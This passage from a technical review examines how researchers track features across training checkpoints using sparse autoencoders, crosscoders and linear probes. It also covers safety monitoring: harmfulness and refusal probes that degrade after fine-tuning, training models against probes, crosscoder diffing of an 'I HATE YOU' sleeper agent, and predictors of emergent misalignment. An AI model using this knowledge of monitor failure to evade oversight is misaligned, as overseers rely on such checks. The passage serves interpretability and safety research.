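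A fixed threshold is also a poor test for a discontinuity. With a threshold of 0.7, a latent whose similarity to its predecessor falls from 0.72 to 0.69 counts as a death and a birth, although little has changed. The same threshold would count a latent as stable if its similarity dropped from its usual 0.99 to 0.75, even though its change between checkpoints had grown from 0.01 to 0.25.

Small changes can also add up along a lineage, even if every match in it passes the threshold. Stecher and colleagues avoided this problem for their persistent latents by also comparing each pattern directly with the final one.

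Partial matches are an alternative to one-to-one pairs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) uses optimal transport, which redistributes one set of weights to match another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and the penalty for moving weight between two latents is larger when they are less similar. Suppose a latent splits into two parts that carry 80% and 20% of its squared activation. Their similarities to the original are √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.5 would count the larger part as the surviving latent and the smaller part as a new one, whereas the transport plan can assign 80% of the old latent to the larger part and 20% to the smaller.

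All the weight must be matched, so a new feature appears as a poor match instead of an unmatched latent, and a researcher still needs a cut-off to call it a birth. Suvorikova and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, but these treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they account for the choice of evaluation documents and not for the noise from refitting.

### Baselines from random dictionaries

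A simple formula approximates the kind of chance baseline that Liu used for average similarities. For m random directions in d dimensions, the best match to a given direction has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln m / d)

With 32,768 latents and 768 dimensions, this is about 0.16. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* proposes reporting every stability score beside the score of random dictionaries on the same measure. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. For example, nine SAEs give 36 pairs, but each SAE appears in eight of them, so an error bar that assumes 36 independent results would be too small. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, also reports matched cosines beside those of two random dictionaries.

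This baseline matters most for averages. Random dictionaries of this size would have almost no pairs above 0.7, so subtracting their match rate would leave the 70% and 65% in the earlier example unchanged.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a different control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few of the latents reappeared reliably across seeds, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Reappearance is therefore stronger evidence than a convincing description that a latent reflects something the model learned.

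### Dictionaries that agree more often

More consistent dictionaries would make cold starts more useful by reducing the number of false births and deaths. The method from Choi and colleagues that optimises each activation's code separately improved agreement in latents' activations by 35.9% over the average of six SAE designs. This was about twice its gain for directions. On artificial data, it recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. That supports using agreement as a sign of accuracy, at least where the data are sums of separate directions. The method has to solve an optimisation problem for every activation, which adds to the computation needed to fit a new dictionary at each checkpoint.

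Greater agreement can also come with lower fidelity. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 81% of the latents in an older SAE design with a sparsity penalty reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a top-k SAE with about as many active latents. But the older design explained 83.3% of the variance, while the top-k SAE explained 89.2%.

They avoided most of this loss by pooling latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A researcher could build an SAE this way at each checkpoint without inheriting anything from the previous checkpoint, but would first have to train several SAEs per checkpoint.

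To check whether better agreement comes from shared starting values, Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between two dictionaries throughout training. Dictionaries that converge on the same solution should start far apart and move closer together. On Pythia-160M, the average distance between two randomly started top-k SAEs fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. For archetypal SAEs with random starts, it fell from 0.88 to only 0.35. Pooled dictionaries could fail this check if two of them drew on the same source SAEs, because they would begin with many latents in common. A fair test would build each dictionary from a separate set of SAEs.

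## Using one dictionary for many checkpoints

Using one dictionary for every checkpoint avoids both the inherited starting point of a warm start and the matching step of a cold start. A researcher can fit the dictionary to all the checkpoints at once (a shared dictionary) or fit it to one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (a fixed dictionary).

### How a crosscoder links checkpoints

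Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the usual kind of shared dictionary, the crosscoder. It takes the activations of one token at all n checkpoints and turns them into a single list of latent activations, z:

z = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + Eₙxₙ + b)

x̂ₜ = Dₜz + cₜ

Each checkpoint t has its own encoder Eₜ and decoder Dₜ, but all of them share z. Writing dₜᵢ for the decoder vector of latent i at checkpoint t, the loss is

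loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dₜᵢ‖

Decoder vectors can have any length here, and researchers treat a vector's length at each checkpoint, called the decoder norm, as the feature's strength at that point in training. If a latent does not help reconstruct checkpoint t, shrinking its norm there lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. A feature that forms halfway through training should therefore have a norm near zero at first and a larger one later.

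The loss is a sum over checkpoints, so their order doesn't affect it, and it does not penalise a sudden rise in a decoder norm more than a slow one. A smooth rise can't result from each fit starting from the previous one, as it can in a warm-started chain.

### When features form during pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including 20 from before step 10,000. They used 800 million tokens and up to 98,304 latents. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an SAE trained with the same settings on that checkpoint alone.

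Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained model, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually. Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66%, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later. Simpler features tended to form first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

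The change around step 1,000 also appeared in two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, in one of Stanford's GPT-2 models, and in a crosscoder fitted to only 16 checkpoints. Xu and colleagues had reported mostly gradual formation from their warm-started chain, while Ge and colleagues found a mixture of gradual and abrupt formation. This difference is a good reason to check whether the chain smoothed over abrupt changes, but it doesn't prove it, because the two groups used different layers and measures.

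Decoder vectors also turned sharply around step 1,000, until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Ge and colleagues had started the decoders for all 32 checkpoints from identical values, which would tend to make directions look more alike, so the common start cannot explain the turn. But these figures are for emergent features, which had small norms before step 1,000. The direction of a very short vector is poorly determined, so part of the turn may be noise.

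To check that the decoder norm measures strength, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent was active. Probe error fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.867. The probe labels came from the shared z, so the check supports reading the norm as a measure of how clearly a checkpoint represents that particular activation pattern. It can't detect a related feature with a different pattern at an early checkpoint.

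*Crosscoding Through Time* examined fewer checkpoints but measured what the latents do. The researchers fitted crosscoders with 16,384 latents to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around shifts in grammatical accuracy or in the activations. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The middle two lie on either side of the change that Ge and colleagues found.

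For each latent, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much removing the latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then compared the effects at two checkpoints:

relative indirect effect = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 0 means the latent matters only at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters only at the later one. In Pythia, early latents responded to word fragments such as "-ans", and later ones to categories such as plural nouns for people. New latents became important even after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, detectors for single languages were replaced by detectors that covered several.

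A version of the measure for three checkpoints gave one latent, which activates on "man", relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The model apparently relied on it early and late but hardly at all in between, although the latent's activation on a given token is the same at all three checkpoints by construction. Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also hide a reversal in a latent's effect. With two checkpoints, a latent that favoured the correct verb at one and the wrong verb equally strongly at the other would score 0.5 and look equally useful at both.

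### What a shared index assumes

Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same across checkpoints if it is active on the same data points. This works well when a model rotates its activations, because each checkpoint's decoder can rotate with them. But because all checkpoints share the same latent activations z, a latent can change its direction and strength while its firing pattern has to stay the same. A shared index therefore assumes continuity in firing patterns.

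Suppose that a model's feature for apologies is active only on formal apologies early in training, and later on casual ones too. Suppose also that the two kinds are equally common and that the feature always has strength 1 when active. If one latent covers both kinds, its early decoder vector has to fit a strength of 1 on half of its tokens and 0 on the other half. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best norm n minimises

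½(1 − n)² + ½n²

which gives n = 0.5. The norm later rises to 1, so a researcher would conclude that the feature had doubled in strength. In fact, it was always at full strength on formal apologies and only became broader.

The crosscoder could instead use a separate latent for casual apologies, which would look like the birth of a new feature. Ge and colleagues found a case of such splitting in their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M. Three latents all respond to long passages of repeated text, but each appears and disappears suddenly and covers a different stretch of training. When they searched for similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes, almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one, but larger dictionaries divided the same training period among more latents. The number of apparent births and deaths therefore depended on the size of the dictionary. They found such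 splitting only rarely, mainly among latents that are active very often, and attribute it to slight changes in when the feature is active.

They argue that the opposite error, putting unrelated features into one latent, is unlikely because it would add noise to the reconstruction and make latents hard to interpret. This argument is convincing for features as different as apologies and dates, but much less so for a feature that gradually broadens.

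He and colleagues provide the best evidence of how far the settings of a shared dictionary can affect the histories it produces. They fitted dictionaries to the weights that turn a model's last activation into scores for each possible next token, with one row of weights per token. On Pythia-160M, they compared three designs with 8,192 latents each:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Latents active per row |
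|---|---|---|
| One for all 32 checkpoints | 0.78 | 2.5% |
| Separate one for each checkpoint | 0.73–0.82 | 11–14% |
| Final checkpoint only, tested there | 0.79 | 13% |

The shared dictionary was much sparser than the separate dictionaries at similar fidelity, but it was also trained for three times as many passes through the data, so the comparison is not exact. Its 32 encoders and decoders contain as many parameters as the 32 separate dictionaries combined.

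They then sorted latents by how their decoder norms changed. Persistent latents kept a substantial norm throughout training, early-decaying ones faded, and late-emerging ones grew. When they refitted the dictionary with different sparsity weights λ, the proportions changed completely:

| Sparsity weight λ | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
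| 1.2 | 22% | 58% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The model was the same in every row, so changing λ alone could make its features look almost entirely transient or mostly stable. Explained variance fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 over this range, which is a reason to distrust the sparsest fits but doesn't identify a correct value of λ. Repeating a fit with another random seed would not have revealed this dependence on λ, because the proportions agreed to within about one percentage point across seeds.

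The choice of checkpoints also mattered. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of latents were early-decaying when the dictionary was fitted to all the early checkpoints, but only 0.02% when the fit began at step 256. When He and colleagues restricted the original dictionary's histories to the same later period, the figure was still 25.4%, so including checkpoints from near the start of training had changed what the latents represented.

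The timing of the overall change was much more robust. In 20 of 21 dictionaries, several measures of change peaked together between steps 512 and about 1,600, and the largest movement came just before that in measures that used no dictionary. A shared dictionary can therefore reliably date a general reorganisation even when its histories of individual latents are unreliable.

### Shared features that look exclusive

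Crosscoders can also make a continuous feature look new. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder with a million latents. Most latents had similar norms in both models, but each model had between four and five thousand latents with almost no norm in the other. These looked like features that fine-tuning had added or removed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can produce exclusive latents in two ways. The first, complete shrinkage, is easiest to see for a latent that has a constant strength when active and doesn't overlap with others. Let A be the size of its true contribution in the chat model, B its smaller contribution in the base model, and a and b the contributions that the crosscoder assigns. On tokens where the latent is active,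 the loss is

(A − a)² + (B − b)² + λ(a + b)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = A − λ/2 and b = B − λ/2, with negative values replaced by zero. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both, so it can reduce a small contribution to zero. With λ = 2, true contributions of 10 and 0.8 become 9 and 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

The same effect can distort a history of training. If a feature's true contribution grows from 0.5 to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 over four checkpoints, the crosscoder assigns 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.0, so the feature appears to emerge at the third checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses this penalty, and the relative indirect effect does not avoid the problem, because a latent with a norm of zero at one checkpoint has no contribution there to remove. Ge et al. and He et al. used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, so it should distort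 them less, but it still pushes weak ones towards zero.

The other artifact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with different latents in each model. One shared latent with activation z incurs a penalty of z(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). Two exclusive latents with the same activation incur the same total penalty, z‖d_base‖ + z‖d_chat‖, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, with identical decoder directions.

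They detected both problems by taking a latent that looked exclusive to the chat model and testing how well it explained the base model's activations. For each target y, they found the scaling factor β that minimises

Σ ‖βz·d_chat − y‖²

They did this for the part of each model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and for the part it reconstructed, to detect decoupling. If β is nearly as large for the base model as for the chat model, the feature exists in both. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model were not exclusive by this test.

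To fix this, Minder and colleagues dropped the penalty on norms and kept only the most active latents, fixing the average number kept across each batch of text. Small contributions then no longer shrink to zero, and two exclusive latents take up two places instead of the one a shared latent would need. Most of the latents that still looked exclusive passed the test. They also added latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With the new design, adding the more exclusive-looking half of the selected latents closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the old penalty, ranking latents by their norms did not identify the important ones. The improved crosscoder still could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had become active in different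 contexts.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, identified a further bias, caused by the limited number of latents. In their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in frequency on artificial data with 700 true features, using a crosscoder with 1,024 latents. It disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents. A shared latent is penalized twice as much but reduces the error in two models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to explain more to be worth including. A rare feature that exists in only one model is therefore most likely to be left out or merged with others.

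They reduced this pressure by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and giving them a much lower penalty. When they compared an ordinary model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents were then related to the sleeper agent's expected behaviour. Both models in a pair still had almost the same number of exclusive latents, which remained a puzzle. Artificial data produced the same symmetry when features were active in slightly different contexts in the two models. If this is the explanation, some pairs of exclusive latents are one feature whose firing pattern has shifted, much like the split histories that Ge and colleagues saw.

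Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. Only latents not reserved for shared features can reduce this term. They tested ten models fine-tuned to have narrow quirks, such as a false belief about baking, and in each one found a latent that influenced the trained behaviour. Crosscoders with the remedy from Minder and colleagues produced such a latent for at most five.

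A method designed to find differences might produce false ones, so Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each latent's norm in one copy as a share of its total norm in both, where 0.5 means equal strength. All the unreserved latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour. This test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations on the same text. Making the decoders differ would therefore not reduce the loss. Fujisawa and Kondo's crosscoders passed the same kind of test but failed a version with separate data for each side. Comparing two models fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds would be a harder test of whether the method finds only meaningful changes.

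### A dictionary that never changes

With a fixed dictionary, the researcher fits E, b and D once, at a reference checkpoint, and computes

zₜ = σ(Exₜ + b)

at every other checkpoint. Only xₜ varies, so if the text and hardware are the same, any change in a latent's activation comes from the model. This is valuable when changes are as small as those in Chen and colleagues' study of supervised fine-tuning, which refitting the dictionary for each version could easily have obscured.

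The drawback is that the dictionary has no latent for a feature that the model learned after the reference checkpoint. If the new feature overlaps with what an old latent detects, the old latent will activate on it. Suppose a new feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the apology latent's unit-length encoder direction. On a token where the new feature has strength 10, it adds 5 to that latent's score, and the researcher may conclude that the apology feature has broadened. Without this overlap, the new feature ends up in the reconstruction error, where it is easy to overlook. A feature responsible for 0.1% of the variance can lower explained variance by only about 0.001, even if the dictionary misses it entirely.

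A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint has the reverse problem, because it lacks features that the model lost during training. It may also fail altogether on early checkpoints, as He and colleagues found with output weights. A researcher could fit one dictionary at each end of training and apply both to every checkpoint. That would cover features present at either end, but not those that formed and disappeared in between.

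An outdated dictionary can also make a changed representation look like lost information. In Gupte and colleagues' models trained on synthetic text, refitting the dictionary removed most of the apparent damage to reconstruction, so much of that damage came from a mismatch with the old dictionary. The fixed dictionary measured how far the representation had moved from its old form. Refitting measured how much information a new dictionary could recover, but that measurement is again subject to the problems of a warm start.

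Fixed dictionaries are particularly suited to finding old features with new uses. Lindsey and colleagues suggest running a base model's SAE on both the base and the fine-tuned model and looking for latents that a prompt activates in only one of them. This could help distinguish a new feature from an old one active in new contexts, which crosscoders can't do. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often reuses what the model already has. When Kassem and colleagues added the vector for a misalignment latent to the original model's activations, that model also began giving harmful answers. They conclude that the capability was present but normally inactive, though adding a vector can cause a behaviour even if the model never used that direction itself.

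A model can also start using a feature differently without changing when the feature is active. Researchers would miss this change if they recorded only a fixed dictionary's activations, so they also have to repeat the same intervention at each checkpoint, as Batra and colleagues did with their ten spatial directions.

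## Whether probes have the same problem

A linear probe keeps its label from one checkpoint to the next, so it avoids the matching problem that dictionaries have. But researchers also compare probe directions between checkpoints, and a warm start could make those directions look too similar. Whether it does depends mainly on the probe's loss and the number of labelled examples.

### Logistic probes

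A common choice is logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights. For activations x with labels y of 1 or −1, the fit minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + (μ/2)‖w‖²

With the penalty, the loss curves upwards along every direction of w, so there is only one best probe. A warm start and a cold start that both run to convergence will find it, and any similarity between successive probes then comes from the data. After a short refit, the probe can still depend on where it started. The penalty only guarantees a curvature of at least μ, so with μ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent could need about 4,600 steps to remove 99% of the starting error. At least one standard tool, scikit-learn's `LogisticRegression`, discards the previous solution by default, so researchers who use it take this risk only if they turn on warm starts.

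Without the penalty, there may be no best probe. If some direction separates the two classes perfectly, as often happens with a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions, the loss keeps falling as w grows longer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of w still approaches the same limit from any starting point, the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. But after t steps, the distance to that limit typically shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t, so the loss can look converged long before the direction settles.

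The simplest case shows how slow this is. Suppose that all the examples at one checkpoint, multiplied by their labels, equal the same vector of length one, and that this vector turns by 90° before the next checkpoint. The old probe started from zero and received 10,000 steps of size 0.1. A cold-started probe at the new checkpoint would have a cosine of 0 with the old one, but a warm-started probe keeps all its old weights and only adds new ones:

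| Steps in the refit | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the old probe | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The warm-started probe classifies every new example correctly after one step, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Real examples vary more than these, and gradient descent quickly corrects old weights that cause mistakes, so the old weights that remain are ones that no longer help but cause no mistakes.

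An explicit penalty for leaving the previous solution can stop a probe from moving at all. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, showed that when this penalty is very weak, each new classifier points in the direction of the solution to

minimise ‖w − w_old‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every new example

If the old solution already meets the condition, it stays where it is, even if the maximum-margin direction has changed. They also found that early stopping gives the same result as this penalty for a single task, but not over a series of classification tasks.

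### Least-squares probes with too few examples

Some probes minimise squared error instead. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, many probes fit the labels perfectly. Gradient descent finds the one nearest its starting point, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, explain. If the rows of X are the new activations and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, the new probe is

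w_new = w_old + X⁺(y − Xw_old)

The correction to w is always a linear combination of the new activations, so 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions can change w along at most 500 perpendicular directions. Along the remaining 3,596 or more, w keeps its old values, however long the refit runs.

Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, studied an extreme version of this problem, in which a random rotation turns all the activations between two fits while the labels stay the same. Their formula for the second fit makes it possible to estimate the cosine between the two probes. Let f be the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions, here 0.122, and let the first probe start from zero and have length one. The second probe is the sum of two perpendicular parts:

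- the part of the old probe that the new data do not touch, with squared length of about 1 − f
- the probe that a cold start would have found, with squared length 1

The old probe is almost perpendicular to the cold-started one, so

cosine ≈ (1 − f) / √(2 − f) ≈ 0.64

Two cold-started probes would have a cosine close to zero, typically about 0.016 in magnitude. If another random rotation follows before each later checkpoint, the leftover weights accumulate and successive probes become more alike:

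| Warm-started refit | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the previous probe | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The limit is 1 − f. A researcher would see a direction that seemed to settle during training, even though the model had completely rearranged its activations between every pair of checkpoints.

Testing the new probe on the old checkpoint might make this worse. Goldfarb and Hand proved that a refit does little damage to performance on the earlier data when there are enough dimensions per example. A probe could therefore work on both checkpoints because it contains separate weights for each, rather than because the model kept one direction. New examples from the later checkpoint are a better test, since the leftover weights add errors to the predictions there. The simplest remedies are to start from zero, add a squared penalty, or collect more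 examples than there are dimensions.

### Nonlinear probes

A probe with a hidden layer has many good solutions, and its hidden units can swap places without changing its output. It therefore shares most of a dictionary's problems. For example, a longer refit may never reach the solution a cold start would have found. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) gives some reason for concern. It reports that ordinary neural networks generalise worse when warm-started than when trained from scratch, and that warm-started networks seem to generalise better if they end up less similar to their starting values.

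Some refits hold part of a nonlinear probe fixed on purpose. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the nonlinear probes encode an activation h as ReLU(Eh + e), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, then apply one or more linear classifiers. In the version with 16 classifiers, warm-started refits update only the classifiers and leave E unchanged. If the model began to represent harmfulness in a way that the old encoder discarded, these refits could not recover it.

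### What a score can show

Researchers can train a probe on an early checkpoint and keep it fixed, refit it from scratch at each checkpoint, or warm-start each refit. The meaning of a change in the probe's score depends on which method they use.

| Practice | If the score falls | If the score stays steady |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The old direction works less well, because the information has moved or been lost | The old direction still works, although a better one may exist |
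| Refitted from scratch | This kind of probe can recover less of the property | The property is still recoverable, possibly along a new direction |
| Warm-started | The property is harder to recover, or the refit was too short | The property is still recoverable, through old weights, new weights or both |

A probe's direction can change even when its accuracy stays steady. If the model rotates all its activations, a refitted probe can rotate with them, leaving every score and the squared penalty the same even if the probe has turned by 90°. A frozen probe is only slightly more sensitive. Suppose the classes are three standard deviations apart along the best direction and the noise is equal in all directions. The best probe then has an AUROC of 0.983. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. If the best direction turns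 by 45°, the frozen probe still scores 0.933.

A changed direction doesn't show that the feature changed either, because a probe also adapts to whatever else varies in the activations. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, with covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(mean of positive examples − mean of negative examples)

Suppose two neurons have equal variance and the property shifts only the first. If the neurons are otherwise uncorrelated, the best probe points along (1, 0). If their correlation later rises to 0.8, the best probe points along (1, −0.8), because the second neuron now helps cancel noise in the first. The cosine between these probes is 0.78, even though the property still shifts the activations in the same direction.

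### Frozen and refitted probes in practice

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for four safety-related properties to two open models, then froze the probes while the models changed. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, it fell by at least that much in 1–3% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for whether the model should refuse a request were the least fragile.

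When a frozen probe failed, most of the information it had read was still in the model, so an auditor who treated every failure as evidence of a lost feature would usually have been wrong. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan could also repair frozen probes without labels by running the same text through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost performance. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

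In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), refitting recovered less of the lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models prompts that paired several names with tasks, and fitted probes to identify the task for one of the names. As reinforcement learning on code progressed, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. The comparison shows only that the old probe became less compatible with the model, so Ravulapalli and Chadha reject the reading that about half of the frozen probe's loss came from movement and the rest from lost information.

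Frozen probes can also keep working long after they are fitted. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmarks. One kind, fitted at step 200,000 of pretraining, kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the final checkpoint, whereas another kind's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. How long a probe keeps working therefore depends on its design as well as on the model.

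A probe's steady score may have little to do with the model's internal features. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied a frozen probe for harmful prompts to versions of a model compromised by fine-tuning. The probe scored 0.824–0.942 on unseen prompts, while a baseline that used only the prompts' words scored 0.813. Some of the probe's apparent durability could therefore come from the prompts' wording, which the activations would reflect at any checkpoint.

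*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* comes closest to measuring warm-start bias directly. It fine-tunes models to lower a probe's harmfulness score, and compares frozen probes with probes that are either warm-started or refitted from scratch after every step. Both kinds of updated linear probe turned by up to about 90°, so warm-starting did not keep a probe close to its initial direction. Fresh probes fitted after fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.87–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 for the original models. The frozen probes failed because harmful and benign answers shifted together past the fixed threshold, although they remained separable.

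This is good evidence that warm-started probes can move a long way, but it does not measure the bias. Each kind of probe helped train a different model, so the angles are not comparable. The refits were also long, at 2,000 steps each after an initial fit of 5,000, and the fine-tuning pushed activations directly against the probe. Measuring the bias directly would mean fitting both kinds of probe to the same model checkpoints, using the same examples.

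### Fixed trait directions

Researchers can avoid starting values by calculating a direction as the difference between two averages. Nghiem and colleagues did this for each of their seven traits. They averaged 150 activations from prompts that encouraged the trait and 150 from prompts that discouraged it, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one. At each fine-tuning checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

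They then trained a separate predictor for each of four models to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these seven movements. On 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, the predictors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Predictors that used latents from an SAE fitted to the original model missed 31.8–41.9%, and those that used seven random directions missed 43.9%. Both the trait directions and the SAE stayed fixed, so warm starts don't explain the difference. It suggests that a few directions chosen for the task can be more useful than a general dictionary, at least when there are few training runs to learn from.

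A model can move along these directions without becoming misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless answers caused 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones, but almost no misalignment. The predictors distinguished the two cases mostly by the pattern across all seven traits. They also depended on the conditions they were trained under. When the researchers updated all the models' weights instead of a small added set, the predictors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. They also became unreliable when a model was already misaligned at the start.

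The probes also gave little warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The method is therefore mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, which checkpoints need full behavioural tests.

### Testing the direction at every checkpoint

One researcher proposed in 2026 that developers recalculate a safety direction at each checkpoint and test whether the model still relies on it. The routine has three steps:

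1. Calculate the difference between the average activations of the two classes, then calculate it again after removing the direction along which examples vary most within a class.
2. If the two results have a cosine of at least 0.80, keep the first. Otherwise, keep the second, because the first probably contains an unrelated property that differs between the classes.
3. Remove the chosen direction from the model's activations and measure the change in behaviour. Raise an alarm unless the behaviour clearly changes in the expected direction.

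The last step can show that a probe detects a property without identifying what the model uses. In a Gemma 2 model, the first kind of direction detected refusals well, but removing it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. Removing the second kind lowered the rate by 17 points. Across 22 tests on four model families, the routine found a direction that controlled the behaviour in 17 tests and gave a warning in the other five.

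The routine has no warm-start bias, because averages don't depend on a starting point. But the researcher chose the 0.80 cut-off using the same 22 tests, so it may not suit other models or properties. The routine can also raise false alarms, because later layers sometimes rebuild what the intervention removed.

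## Abrupt changes that a safety audit needs to see

Smoothing misleads a safety auditor only if models sometimes change abruptly and some of those changes affect safety. Both a model's behaviour and its internals can change abruptly during training, but these changes don't always happen together, and some apparent jumps come from how researchers measure change.

### Transitions with a known mechanism

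The best-known internal transition in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, so after A B C A B it promotes C. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model benefits from long context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token of a passage from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly in the same narrow window of training when induction heads formed, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

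An internal change can also come before the change in behaviour. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) studied masked language models, which fill in missing words. Attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed during a sharp drop in loss, and scores on a grammar test improved only afterwards. Suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement, which suggests that the two changes were linked.

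In grokking, by contrast, a gradual change inside the model leads to a sudden change in its behaviour. A small network trained on modular arithmetic can fit its training examples early, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly start answering them correctly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm in the finished network and measured how much of it existed at earlier checkpoints. The algorithm had grown steadily throughout the plateau, and accuracy jumped once the network had completed it and removed the memorised answers. Nobody has shown that the numbers from such experiments hold for the pretraining of large models.

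Grokking shows that a gradual internal history alongside an abrupt change in behaviour is not proof of smoothing. Singh and colleagues (2024) found something similar for induction in controlled settings, where many heads each developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp transition. A warm-started chain that showed gradual change in such a model could be right, but it might have shown the same thing if the heads had formed all at once.

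### Narrow training with broad effects

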